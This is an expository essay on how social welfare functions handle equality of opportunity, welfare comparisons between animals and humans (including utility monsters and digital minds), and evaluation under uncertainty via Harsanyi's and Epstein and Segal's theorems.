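Maya and Leo have the same preferences, so every difference between them comes from skill, which neither chose. Mirrlees wanted to offset "the unmerited favours that some of us receive from our genes". But suppose Nia is as skilled as Maya and earns as little as Leo because she prefers free time. A welfare function based on income treats the gap between Maya and Nia the same as the gap between Maya and Leo, though many people think only the second should be corrected.

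Theories of equality of opportunity divide the causes of a person's income into circumstances, such as parents' income, sex or place of birth, and effort, which covers whatever we hold the person responsible for. *Measuring inequality and welfare when some inequalities matter more than others* (Fleurbaey, Moramarco and Peragine, 2024) describes two principles behind these theories. *Compensation* requires removing inequality due to circumstances. *Reward* concerns how income should depend on effort. Most empirical work uses a version called "utilitarian reward", which is neutral about any inequality that effort causes.

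To apply these principles, economists group people into "types" with the same circumstances. Suppose the children of rich parents earn £20,000 if they make little effort and £30,000 if they make a lot, while the children of poor parents earn £10,000 and £40,000. Half of each type make little effort and half make a lot. Dirk van de Gaer's 1993 measure is the average income of the worst-off type. Both types average £25,000, so it shows no inequality between them. The economist John Roemer's measure takes the lower income at each effort level and averages the results, which gives (£10,000 + £30,000)/2, or £20,000. This is below £25,000 because circumstances affect income at both effort levels, even though the differences cancel out on average.

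Both measures apply maximin between types, which is a strong form of aversion. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, allow any degree of it. Their function is

V = −(1/θ) × ln(sum of q × e^(−θU) over all types)

where *q* is a type's share of the population, *U* is the average utility of its members' incomes, and θ (theta) sets the aversion to inequality of opportunity. For money they use the logarithm of income as utility. This is the Kolm–Pollak equivalent with types in place of individuals and θ in place of α. When θ is 0, it is the utilitarian average, and as θ grows without limit, only the worst-off type counts.

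In one example, a fifth of people have rich parents, and 90% of these earn $2 while the rest earn $1. Only 40% of the people with poor parents earn $2. Overall, half the population earns each amount. At θ = 0, the society is as good as one in which everyone earns $1.41. At θ = 2 the figure falls to $1.39, and as θ grows without limit it approaches $1.32. The figure falls because the function gives more weight to people with poor parents as θ rises. They are 80% of the population, but at θ = 2 a gain in their average utility has a weight of 89%. If half of each type earned $2, the overall distribution of income would be the same, but the figure would be $1.41 for every θ.

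As with the Kolm–Pollak function, a variance penalty is a reasonable approximation when the types' average utilities are close together. Here λ is θ/2, and the variance is between those averages, not between individuals' utilities.

Wienand and colleagues applied the function to Americans born between the 1940s and the 1980s, using parents' income to define types. A 10% higher parental income went with a 2.6% higher income for children born in the 1950s and 3.8% for those born in the 1960s. Because of this weaker link, the 1950s group ranked higher than the 1960s group when θ was high, but the 1960s group ranked higher when θ was low because its average was slightly better. The 1940s group came first and the 1980s group last for every θ, though the survey included so few people that sampling error makes even that less certain.

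Regional rankings were more sensitive to θ. Among the 50 largest local labour markets, Bridgeport ranked 7th and Los Angeles 39th at θ = 0, but Los Angeles ranked above Bridgeport when only the worst-off type counted. Only Boston, Jacksonville and New Orleans kept the same rank for all θ between 0 and 2. With no upper limit on θ, no place did, and the average range was nearly 18 ranks. Any ranking of places by opportunity therefore depends on a choice of θ, even if that choice isn't stated.

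### When effort depends on circumstances

One objection is that effort depends partly on circumstances. A child whose parents cannot help with homework, and who knows few adults with good jobs, may study less for reasons the child did not choose. If we count hours of study as effort, we excuse part of the inequality we meant to correct.

Roemer measures effort by a person's rank within their type. Suppose children of poor parents study between 5 and 15 hours a week, children of rich parents study between 10 and 20, and both groups are spread evenly over their range. A poor child who studies for 12 hours is ahead of 70% of that group, and so is a rich child who studies for 17. We treat the two as having tried equally hard and attribute the five-hour difference to their circumstances.

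This method accounts only for the influence of the circumstances used to define the types. Two children of poor parents may study for different lengths of time because one has an undiagnosed illness or a better teacher, and the method would attribute the difference to effort. The results for the United States are especially open to this criticism, since parents' income was the only circumstance that Wienand and colleagues used.

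Some philosophers reply that the causes of effort don't matter. Ronald Dworkin held people responsible for preferences that they identify with, wherever these came from. On this view, Nia has no claim to compensation if she is glad to be someone who values free time, even if she learned to value it from her parents. That is plausible for Nia, who could have earned more, but less so for someone who grew up expecting little and has come to endorse modest ambitions.

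Fleurbaey and colleagues give inequality within types some weight because some circumstances are hidden, though less weight than inequality between types. Their measure applies the Atkinson function twice. We first find each type's equally distributed equivalent income, using a parameter ω (omega). We then find the equally distributed equivalent of those incomes, using a parameter β (beta) that is at least as large as ω. If ω is 0, only gaps between types' average incomes matter. If ω equals β, the measure is the ordinary Atkinson function, which ignores types.

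A positive ω also prevents some odd results. Suppose two people with rich parents have incomes of £60,000 and £10,000, and two with poor parents have £30,000 and £10,000. Under the transfer principle, moving £5,000 from the person on £30,000 to the person with rich parents on £10,000 does not make things worse. But with β = 1 and ω = 0, the score falls from about £26,500 to £25,600, because the money goes to the advantaged type. With ω = 0.5, the score rises slightly, from £23,600 to £23,700. A large enough gap between β and ω can always recreate the conflict, so giving priority to disadvantaged groups means accepting some violations of the transfer principle between individuals.

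The choice of ω had a large effect on the results for France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Fleurbaey and colleagues defined types by sex, place of birth and parents' education and occupation. With β = 1 and ω = 0, measured inequality was rarely more than 20% of the ordinary Atkinson index, but with ω = 0.5 it was more than half. In 2005, Spain had the most unequal incomes of the four countries but the least inequality between types, so it could rank as the most or least unequal depending on ω.

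If utility is the logarithm of income and the types are equally large, the function with θ ranks societies exactly as the mixed measure does with ω = 1 and β = 1 + θ. Even at θ = 0, the function then penalises unequal incomes within a type, because the logarithm gives a pound more weight when it goes to someone poorer. A designer who wants to avoid penalising income differences due to effort at all would have to use income itself as the utility.

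Someone who thinks that circumstances explain all effort can make every person a separate type. With logarithmic utility, the function then becomes an ordinary Atkinson function of income with η = 1 + θ, and it treats Nia's low income the same as Leo's.

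## When beings differ in how good their lives can be

Maya and Leo differ in skill, but Leo's life could in principle be as good as Maya's. A mouse's best possible life, however, may be worse than a human's. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* gives an example in which the best mouse life scores 10 and the best human life scores 100. A mouse at 9 is thriving and a human at 10 is far below their potential, but a function that favours whoever is worse off would favour the mouse because its score is lower.

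The philosopher Peter Vallentyne raised this problem in *Of Mice and Men: Equality and Animals* (2005). If mice count morally and are much worse off than nearly all humans, reducing inequality seems to require a huge transfer of resources from humans to mice. He called this the "problematic conclusion". The utilitarian function avoids the conclusion, at least in this form.

Crummett, in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks* (2021), doubts that the conclusion follows in practice, drawing on Brouwer and van der Deijl's *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (2020). Beings who can flourish more can presumably also suffer more, so the worst-off humans may be worse off than any mouse. We can also usually do much more for a human than for a mouse. But this second reply works only if inequality aversion is fairly weak. Under an Atkinson function with η = 2, raising a mouse's welfare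 from 9 to 10 is worth more than raising a human's from 60 to 100.

### Accepting the conclusion or limiting who counts

Some animal ethicists accept that equality favours animals. Horta (2016) argues in *Egalitarianism and Animals* that egalitarians should give priority to animals' interests because animals are worse off than humans. The organisation Animal Ethics takes a similar view, as does the philosopher Catia Faria in a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, *If you're an egalitarian, how come you're a speciesist?* Faria compares an egalitarian who leaves out some of the beings whose lives can go well or badly to a utilitarian who maximises wellbeing only on Wednesdays.

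Faria believes that most animals, farmed or wild, have lives not worth living. If so, they have a strong claim to help on almost any view. But that doesn't settle Vallentyne's case, in which the mouse is already doing nearly as well as a mouse can.

According to Faria, Vallentyne's own solution is to equalise "fortune", which is wellbeing relative to a being's cognitive capacities. A mouse with 9 out of a possible 10 units of wellbeing has more fortune than a human with 60 out of a possible 100. Faria objects that this would weaken the claims of humans with severe cognitive disabilities, because they would need less wellbeing to count as fortunate.

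We could instead apply equality only among beings above some threshold, such as those capable of rational agency. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, argues that such a threshold is hard to defend because rational capacities vary by degree. We would need to explain why reaching the threshold matters so much when differences above it don't matter at all. Arneson compares this to a rule that makes everyone over six feet tall a first-class citizen. If height matters, it is unclear why someone seven feet tall wouldn't have a higher status still.

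### Giving animals a lower moral status

In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that equality applies to animals but gives them weaker claims than people. He rejects "unitarianism", the view that a unit of wellbeing matters equally whoever has it, and defends a hierarchy in which the same unit matters more for beings with a higher moral status.

One of Kagan's main arguments that mice have a lower moral status than people is about distribution. Suppose most people had lives as limited as a mouse's, and a few lived as well as people do now. We would find that extremely objectionable. If mice had the same moral status as people, we should object just as strongly to the actual gap between mice and people, and perhaps leave out expensive cheese for mice to narrow it. Kagan finds this absurd. On his view, the lower status of mice changes what counts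 as a fair distribution. For example, someone who wants every being to have a decent life can set a lower standard of decency for a mouse than for a person.

Kagan also appeals to the intuition that a human's toothache matters more than an equally painful toothache in a mouse. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, replies that a toothache also keeps a human from friendships and projects that a mouse doesn't have, so the human has more wellbeing at stake. To remove this difference, Lloyd imagines a human and a dog who each stub a toe, feel the same brief pain and immediately forget it. It seems to Lloyd that these two pains matter equally.

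Anyone who defends a hierarchy based on mental capacities also has to explain why humans with severe cognitive impairments don't have a lower status. Kagan answers that status depends partly on the capacities someone could have had. A person with brain damage from a car accident could easily have had typical human capacities, while a dog could have had them only in a very different world. Lloyd finds it hard to see why such unrealised possibilities should matter so much.

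### Elves and Greenland sharks

Crummett argues that Kagan's own view has equally strange implications. In many fantasy stories, elves have minds like ours but live many times longer. On Kagan's view, elves therefore have about the same status as we do, but are much better off because they live longer. An egalitarian or prioritarian should then strongly favour humans over elves. Yet readers of these stories don't think elves owe humans compensation for their shorter lives.

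There may be real cases too. Greenland sharks live an estimated three to five hundred years, and mice only a year or two. Crummett supposes that the two have similar mental capacities, and adds that if they don't, another pair of species could be used in the example. If a zookeeper could improve either enclosure and the sharks would benefit much more, few people would think she should choose the mice to make up for their shorter lives.

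Crummett suspects that we object less to inequality when nature causes it than when people do. We would object, for example, if elves lived longer only because society gave them better medical care. If this tendency is justified, a unitarian can also say that the natural gap between mice and humans is unobjectionable. If it isn't, our intuitions about natural gaps are unreliable, including the one Kagan's argument depends on.

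Kagan could reply that everyone in these cases has a decent life for a being of their status, so nobody has a claim to more. But our standard for a decent life seems to depend on how long members of a species usually live. We would think that an elf who died at eighty had missed out on a full life, but we don't think this of a human. If elves and humans have the same status, Kagan's theory requires the same standard for both.

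Crummett's objection seriously weakens the argument from distribution, though it doesn't show that mice and humans have equal status. It also raises a difficulty for welfare functions, which cannot distinguish gaps with natural causes from gaps with social ones. A designer who thinks the cause matters has to add that information, as theories of equality of opportunity do by grouping people into types.

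### Whether a mouse can be as well off as a human

Višak (2022), in *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, rejects the assumption that a mouse's best life is worse than a human's. Faria's 2024 review, *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, gives Višak's reasons. On several theories of wellbeing, including those based on pleasure or the satisfaction of desires, a satisfied pig can be as well off as a satisfied human. Višak also argues that pleasure evolved to guide animals towards their best available options, and that its strength is relative to those options, so animals with simpler lives need not have weaker pleasures.

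The evidence on how strongly animals feel pleasure and pain is mixed. Rethink Priorities points out that a person having a painful medical procedure knows why it is necessary and that it will end, while a dog at the vet does not. Animals that learn less easily may also need stronger pain to teach them what to avoid. But these arguments are about how much pain animals typically feel, and the dispute is about how good or bad their lives can get. Rethink Priorities thinks emotional and social complexity probably widens the range of possible welfare, because emotional suffering can add to physical pain.

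In 2017, Višak also argued that theories on which humans fare much better than animals must be false, because combined with egalitarianism or prioritarianism they would direct resources to animals whose lives are already nearly as good as they can be. This is a weak reason, since how well a mouse's life goes can't depend on whether we like what it implies about dividing resources. The arguments about pleasure and evolution are more relevant.

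Even if mice and humans can be equally well off at any given moment, Vallentyne's problem arises again when we compare whole lives. Višak accepts that a longer good life contains more wellbeing, so a happy cat is worse off overall than a human who is equally happy but lives longer. Višak sees no need to worry about this, because we can't extend a cat's natural lifespan. Faria replies that technology might one day make that possible, and that equality could then require us to do it.

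### Three formulas for a mouse and a human

The choice between these views affects how much a gain to each being counts. Suppose we use an Atkinson function with η = 2, and let *y* be a being's wellbeing and *C* the highest wellbeing it can reach. We can apply the function to *y*, apply it to the fraction *y*/*C*, or apply it to *y*/*C* and then multiply the result by *C*. The last three columns show whose next unit of wellbeing counts for more, and by how much.

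| Formula | Each being's score | Mouse 9/10, human 60/100 | Mouse 9/10, human 10/100 | Mouse 4/10, human 60/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | −1/y | Mouse, 44 times | Mouse, 1.2 times | Mouse, 225 times |
| Fraction of capacity | −C/y | Mouse, 4.4 times | Human, 8.1 times | Mouse, 22.5 times |
| Fraction, then multiplied by capacity | −C²/y | Human, 2.25 times | Human, 81 times | Mouse, 2.25 times |

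The unadjusted formula assumes that only a being's absolute level determines its priority. A thriving mouse therefore counts as very badly off.

Under the fraction formula, the human is worse off than the mouse, because the human is at 60% of capacity and the mouse is at 90%. A gain of one percentage point therefore counts 2.25 times as much for the human as for the mouse. But one unit is 10% of the mouse's range and only 1% of the human's, so a gain of one unit counts 4.4 times as much for the mouse as for the human.

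This formula assumes that gaining a tenth of one's range is equally valuable for all beings who are at the same fraction of their capacity. That makes sense if Višak is right, because 10 and 100 are then just different labels for the same best level. If the ranges really differ, the formula favours beings with small ranges even without any inequality aversion, just as scoring everyone's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1 would.

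Whether dividing by capacity helps the human depends on η. When η is 1, it makes no difference, because ln(y/C) is ln y minus a constant. When η is 0.5, it helps the mouse, whose next unit counts 2.6 times as much as the human's without the adjustment and 8.2 times as much with it.

Multiplying by capacity cancels this bias. A being's priority then depends on the fraction of its capacity it has reached, while the size of a benefit is measured on the common scale. A unit of benefit counts equally for two beings at the same fraction, and at η = 0 the formula is the ordinary utilitarian sum. The formula avoids the problematic conclusion for a mouse at 9, but still gives priority to a mouse at 4 over a human at 60.

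Kagan would go further, because on the hierarchical view each unit of wellbeing is also worth more in a being of higher status. If status were proportional to capacity, we would multiply by capacity again, and the human at 60 would count 22.5 times as much as the mouse at 9. Rethink Priorities warns that basing status directly on capacity for wellbeing risks double counting, since beings with more capacity already have more wellbeing to gain or lose.

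When we apply the third formula to humans, it can give priority to someone who is already better off. Suppose an illness limits one person's wellbeing to 50, and that person is at 40 while someone with the usual capacity of 100 is at 60. Without adjusting for capacity, a unit of wellbeing counts 2.25 times as much for the person who is ill. Under the third formula, it counts 1.8 times as much for the other person, because 40 out of 50 is a higher fraction than 60 out of 100. A designer can avoid this by using the typical human capacity for every human, but then has to explain why the formula should use the capacity typical of a species rather than the individual's own.

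The definition of capacity also matters for animals in bad conditions. Suppose a pig in a narrow crate has a welfare level of 2, the most it can reach there, but could reach 30 outside. If we set its capacity at 2, the pig seems to be doing as well as it can, but if we set it at 30, its next unit of welfare counts 225 times as much under the third formula. Rethink Priorities therefore defines capacity by the normal range for a species, which excludes both the limits imposed by the crate and the welfare a pig could reach with an artificially enhanced brain.

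None of these formulas works for animals whose lives are worse than neutral, because the Atkinson function can't handle negative levels. The Kolm–Pollak function can, but dividing by capacity then makes equal suffering look worse in the animal with less capacity. Suppose a chicken's levels run from −5 to 5 and a human's from −50 to 50. A chicken and a human who are both at −4 are suffering equally, but as fractions of capacity they are at −0.8 and −0.08, so the chicken seems ten times worse off.

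### Utility monsters and digital minds

A human could be in the mouse's position next to a being with a much greater capacity. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", which gain far more wellbeing from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Under the utilitarian function, it would be best to sacrifice everyone else to such a monster.

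A monster could have high wellbeing, a high gain from each unit of resources, or both. Suppose we divide 12 units between a monster and a human who starts at a wellbeing of 10 and gains 1 from each unit. The table shows how many units the monster gets.

| Function | Starts at 1,000, gains 1 per unit | Starts at 10, gains 100 per unit | Starts at 1,000, gains 100 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Any number | 12 | 12 |
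| Gini weights (3 to 1) | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Atkinson, η = 0.5 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Atkinson, η = 1 | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Atkinson, η = 2 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Kolm–Pollak, α = 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

None of the inequality-averse functions here favors a monster merely because its level is high, but some favor one that gains enough per unit of resources. Rank weights of 3 to 1 favor any monster that gains more than three times as much as the human, however far ahead it already is. The Atkinson function with η = 2 and the Kolm–Pollak function avoid this because the monster's weight keeps falling as its level rises.

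A variance penalty also resists the monster, but once the monster is far enough ahead, any further gain to it lowers the score.

Adjusting for capacity can remove the protection. Suppose a monster is at 6,000 out of 10,000, a human is at 60 out of 100, and the monster gains 100 times as much from each unit of resources. With η = 2, the next unit counts 100 times as much for the human under the unadjusted formula, equally for both under the fraction formula, and 100 times as much for the monster under the third formula. The third formula, which puts humans ahead of thriving mice, also puts the monster ahead of humans. Someone who accepts only the first result has to explain why greater capacity matters when comparing humans with mice but not when comparing the monster with humans.

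Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that it may become possible to create "super-beneficiaries", beings that are unusually good at turning resources into wellbeing. A digital mind might run much faster than a human brain and so have more experiences in an hour. Its designers might also make its pleasures more intense, or make it cheaper to keep alive than a human. Shulman and Bostrom use a separate term, "super-patients", for beings whose moral status is higher than ours, which is a different matter from capacity to benefit.

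Intelligence alone would not make a digital mind a super-beneficiary. Rethink Priorities quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example of an immensely intelligent AI with no capacity for joy or suffering. If wellbeing consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, giving this AI more resources would not make it better off.

Copying creates a further problem because inequality aversion protects humans less well against many monsters than against one. Under the Atkinson function with η = 2, the human gets about 10 of the 12 units when there is one monster that starts at 10 and gains 100 per unit. With 14 or more such monsters, the human gets nothing, because the resources are spread so thinly that each monster's level stays low and its next gain still counts heavily. Under maximin, the human still gets about 1.1 units when there are a thousand monsters. Guaranteeing humans a certain share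 would require a separate floor, as with Ana's protected income.

Small animals could create a similar problem. In *Totalism, animals and the repugnant conclusion*, O'Brien points out that species may differ in how efficiently they turn resources into wellbeing. If we could choose which beings to create, maximising total wellbeing might then favour a vast number of animals with lives barely worth living over a smaller number of happier humans.

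### Estimating welfare ranges

Nobody can measure a chicken's welfare range directly, so researchers look for traits that might affect it. Which traits matter depends on the theory of wellbeing. If wellbeing is pleasure and the absence of pain, the intensity of an animal's experiences matters most. If it also includes friendship or knowledge, social and intellectual abilities matter in themselves. It is also unclear how to weigh these traits against each other in animals such as octopuses, which are intelligent but solitary.

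Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project assumed that wellbeing consists only of pleasure and pain. Its researchers looked for evidence of more than 90 traits in 11 farmed species and combined the results using several models. Their middle estimate, published in 2023, was that chickens' range of wellbeing is about a third of humans', with a 90% interval from 0.2% to 87%. These figures allow for the chance that chickens feel nothing.

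That interval is so wide that the middle estimate is a poor basis for precise calculations. The interval also doesn't cover the possibility that the theory of wellbeing is wrong. The project considered that ranges might be equal across species, and Rethink Priorities' *Don’t balk at animal-friendly results* argues that this wouldn't be surprising if only pleasure and pain matter.

The effect of misjudging an animal's capacity depends on the formula. Suppose better housing would raise a hen from 60% to 61% of its capacity, and its true range is a tenth of what an analyst assumed. Under the unadjusted formula with η = 2, the improvement is worth about ten times as much as the analyst calculated, because the hen's absolute level is so much lower. Under the third formula, it is worth a tenth as much. Under the fraction formula, its value doesn't change, so the analyst doesn't need to know how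 the hen's range compares with a human's. But the analyst still has to judge how close the hen is to its own best life, and to assume that 1% of a hen's capacity is worth as much as 1% of a human's.

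## When outcomes are uncertain

Most policies and treatments have uncertain results, so a designer also has to decide how to apply a welfare function under uncertainty. Applying it *ex ante* means calculating each person's expected wellbeing (the average over the possible results, weighted by probability) and scoring the list of those averages. Applying it *ex post* means scoring the list of wellbeing levels under each possible result, then averaging the scores with the same weights. The order makes no difference for the utilitarian function, but it usually does for an inequality-averse one, and each order has a drawback.

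### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a weighted sum from assumptions that do not mention adding people's wellbeing together. In the version that most later writers discuss, there are three:

1. Each person's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory. We can then give every outcome a number, its utility for that person, so that a gamble ranks higher if its average utility is higher.
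2. Society's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society, and it is better for society if it is also better for someone. This is the Pareto principle applied to gambles, or ex ante Pareto.

The theorem says that society must then rank gambles by a sum of people's utilities, each multiplied by a positive weight.

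Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the result by comparing two coin tosses. Give each person's worst outcome a utility of 0, and suppose A could get a utility of *a* and B a utility of *b*. With the first coin, heads gives both people these benefits and tails gives both 0. With the second, heads gives only A the benefit and tails gives only B the benefit. Each person has the same chances with either coin, so by the third premise the coins are equally good. By the second premise, society's score for a coin is the average of its scores for heads and tails. If V is society's score and V(0, 0) is 0, then

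½V(a, b) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b)

The two benefits together are therefore worth the sum of what each is worth alone. When only A's outcome varies, society must rank gambles as A does, so V(a, 0) is a fixed multiple of *a*. Likewise, V(0, b) is a fixed multiple of *b*, so V is a weighted sum of *a* and *b*.

The premises make the weights equal only if we also compare people's levels and require that swapping two people's levels leaves an outcome equally good.

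### Whether the theorem supports utilitarianism

Harsanyi thought his theorem established utilitarianism. Sen objected that "utility" in the theorem is only a number that represents how someone ranks gambles, and it may not measure wellbeing. Suppose a certain wellbeing of 9.5 is better for a person than a coin toss between 16 and 4, although the coin toss averages 10. The person's utility might then be the square root of wellbeing, which makes the coin toss only as good as a certain 9. If everyone's utility has this form, the sum of utilities is the Atkinson function of wellbeing with η = 0.5, so all three of the theorem's premises hold even though utilitarianism is false.

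Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but think the theorem is still important, because it links the right attitude toward inequality with the right attitude toward risk. Someone who accepts the theorem's premises can be averse to unequal wellbeing only if risk aversion about wellbeing is also correct for a single person.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "wellbeing" already had a precise scale. Earlier utilitarians were vague about what made one gain in wellbeing twice as large as another, just as "twice the size" of a box could refer to its length, surface area or volume. Harsanyi used gambles to settle this, and Greaves thinks nobody could have asked for a better defence of the original doctrine.

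John Weymark, who had formalized Sen's criticism, accepted in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) that he and Sen had ignored a relevant feature of expected utility theory. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato think the two critics showed only that utility *might* not measure wellbeing, not that it does not. That seems right, and it leaves the designer to choose a scale for wellbeing. The premises rule out inequality aversion if the scale comes from gambles, but if it comes from noticeable differences or adjusted income, utility and wellbeing can still differ as Sen suggested.

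From here on, assume that a gamble is better for a person exactly when it gives them more expected wellbeing. Any function that is not a weighted sum of wellbeing must then break the second or third premise. Ex ante functions break the second, and ex post functions break the third.

### A prize for one person

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. In his example, a government has one indivisible good to give to A or B, who are alike in every way. It can give the good to A, or toss a coin for it. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good for society, expected utility theory implies that the coin toss is as good as either outcome. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives B a "fair shake".

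We can apply a variance penalty to this choice and add a third option, a coin that gives the good to both people or to neither:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Utilitarian | Penalty applied ex ante | Penalty applied ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets the good for certain | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.25λ | 0.5 − 0.25λ |
| Coin gives it to exactly one | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.25λ |
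| Coin gives it to both or neither | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Applying the penalty ex ante gives the same result as Diamond's, because tossing a coin gives each person an expected wellbeing of 0.5 and leaves no variance to subtract. Applying it ex post makes the first two options tie, because one person always ends up with the good and the other without it.

The last two rows are the coin flips from the proof of Harsanyi's theorem. Each person has a half chance of the good under either flip and is indifferent between the two. But the ex post score is higher for the flip that gives both people the same outcome, which violates Pareto indifference, the rule that society should be indifferent when everybody is.

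The ex post score can also contradict everyone's preferences. If the second coin's prize rises from 1 to 1.1, both people prefer that coin to the third. But with λ = 0.4, it scores 0.43, still below the third coin's 0.5. This problem is separate from the variance penalty's plain Pareto failure, because at this λ no certain gain in the example lowers the score.

### Epstein and Segal's theorem

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, replaced Harsanyi's second premise with conditions that allow a concern for fair chances. They kept expected utility theory for individuals and imposed four conditions on society's ranking:

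- *Strong Pareto* is Harsanyi's third premise.
- *Continuity* means that tiny changes in the chances never abruptly reverse a strict ranking, which excludes leximin.
- *Mixture symmetry* says that if two gambles are equally good, a one-third chance of the first and two-thirds chance of the second is as good as the reverse.
- *Preference for randomisation* says that if two gambles are equally good for society, but one person prefers the first and another prefers the second, a fair coin toss between them is better than either.

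These conditions all hold if and only if society ranks gambles by a function of people's expected utilities with three properties. The function rises whenever someone's expected utility rises. It is higher for a compromise between two equally good lists of expected utilities than for either list. It is also quadratic, meaning that its formula contains only people's expected utilities, their squares and products of two people's expected utilities.

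The squares come from how society's score behaves when two equally good gambles are mixed. Under Harsanyi's premises, the score stays the same as the chance of getting the first gamble rises from 0 to 1. Under mixture symmetry, the score can change, but only symmetrically about the halfway point, and the preference for randomisation means that it peaks there. A quadratic function has this symmetry because it follows a parabola along any straight line, and two points of equal height on a parabola are equally far from its peak. The harder part of the proof shows that only quadratic functions, or functions that give the same rankings, have this symmetry everywhere.

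Epstein and Segal argue that breaking mixture symmetry would show bias. If the claims of those who prefer each gamble balance, society has no reason to favour a lottery that makes one gamble more likely over a lottery with the probabilities reversed. The condition looks modest, but it excludes most Atkinson functions. For example, the sum of square roots ranks (16, 0) and (4, 4) equally. A 75% chance of the first and a 25% chance of the second gives expected levels of (13, 1) and a score of 4.61, while the reverse gives (7, 3) and 4.38. Someone who finds the square-root function reasonable could take this as a reason to doubt the condition.

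The natural extension to three gambles also fails. It requires that, if three gambles are equally good, swapping the chances of any two makes no difference. Epstein and Segal reject it because, when the second and third gambles are the same, it implies that every mixture is equally good and that tossing a coin has no value.

### What the theorem does for variance penalties

The average minus λ times the variance is a quadratic function, so it satisfies the theorem as long as a gain to one person never lowers the score. This is the best theoretical support for a variance penalty. The function also ranks outcomes that involve no chance, because a certain outcome is a gamble with one possible result.

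This support extends only to a penalty on the variance of people's *expected* wellbeing. A penalty on the variance of final outcomes breaks strong Pareto, as the example of the two coins shows. The support also does not establish how large λ should be.

The function has to be increasing only on its domain, which is the set of lists of expected wellbeing that lotteries over the available outcomes can produce. In the prize example, everyone's level stays between 0 and 1, so any λ below 1 is acceptable. Suppose the designer picks 0.5, and larger prizes later become possible. Giving A a prize of 2 scores 0.5, but a prize of 3 scores 0.375, which violates strong Pareto. The designer therefore has to check λ again whenever new outcomes become possible.

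Epstein and Segal's own example avoids this problem. They use

average² − K × variance

for positive levels of wellbeing. Changing the common unit never alters its rankings, and with two people and K = 1 it equals the product of their levels, which ranks outcomes as the Atkinson function with η = 1 does. But K cannot exceed 1/(n − 1) in a group of *n* people if the function is to rise with every gain at all positive levels. With 10,000 people, half close to 0 and half at 20, the largest permitted K lowers the equally distributed equivalent from 10 to only about 9.9995. A quadratic function can be safe over an unlimited range or strongly averse to inequality in a large population, but not both.

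### Tossing the coin again

If a coin toss makes the allocation fairer, the ex ante function seems to favour ignoring the result and tossing again, because after A wins, the options are once more to give the good to A or to toss for it. The same reasoning would apply after every toss, so nobody would ever receive the good.

Epstein and Segal answer that B has already had a fair chance, so the two people no longer have equal claims. Their function changes after each lottery to take account of what might have happened. In one example, two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and two units are worth 3. The welfare function multiplies the two people's expected levels. The best plan is to toss a coin for health and give each person one unit of money. Each person then has an expected level of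 7, and the product is 49.

Suppose A wins. If the planner starts afresh, keeping to the plan yields (12, 2) and a product of 24, while giving B all the money yields (10, 3) and a product of 30, so the planner would break the promise. But if the planner still counts the branch in which B would have won and had 12 to A's 2, the product of expected levels under the plan is 49, as before. Giving B all the money yields expected levels of (6, 7.5) and a product of 45, so the planner keeps to the plan.

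Harsanyi's second reply to Diamond was that even if randomness made allocations fairer, birth and personal history already supply it. He asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature". If it were, we might have to reallocate people's genes at random.

Epstein and Segal agree that we should not reallocate genes, because from a perspective before birth, nature has already assigned them at random, and a second random draw can make things worse. They add that the utilitarian function handles such cases badly. If organ transplants were free and safe, it would assign the same value to leaving a patient with a failed organ and to forcing a randomly chosen person to swap organs with the patient.

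This reply shows that a preference for fair chances is coherent, but the theory does not specify when everyone's chances should have been equal. Suppose the army needs one of two people who differ only in eye colour. If we measure their chances from before birth, a rule that conscripts the green-eyed person may be fair enough, because eye colour was random. Only a new lottery is fair if we measure them from today. The designer has to choose the starting date and keep a record of every lottery since.

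Drawing lots can also prevent favouritism, which is a reason to do it even if fair chances have no value in themselves. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial held that the crew should have chosen by lot, partly because no other method guards against "partiality and oppression".

### What each side gives up

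Besides depending on the past, ex ante functions can rank a change as an improvement when it is certain to make things worse by their own standard. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) imagines a climate change that will help either high or low latitudes and harm the other region. Suppose both regions now have a wellbeing of 10, and the change will produce (20, 1) or (1, 20) with equal probability. Expected wellbeing rises to 10.5 for both, so every ex ante function that satisfies the Pareto principle ranks the change as an improvement. But with η = 1, the equally distributed equivalent will fall from 10 to about 4.5 in either scenario. Fleurbaey regards this ranking as irrational, since someone who knew which scenario was coming would reject the change in either case.

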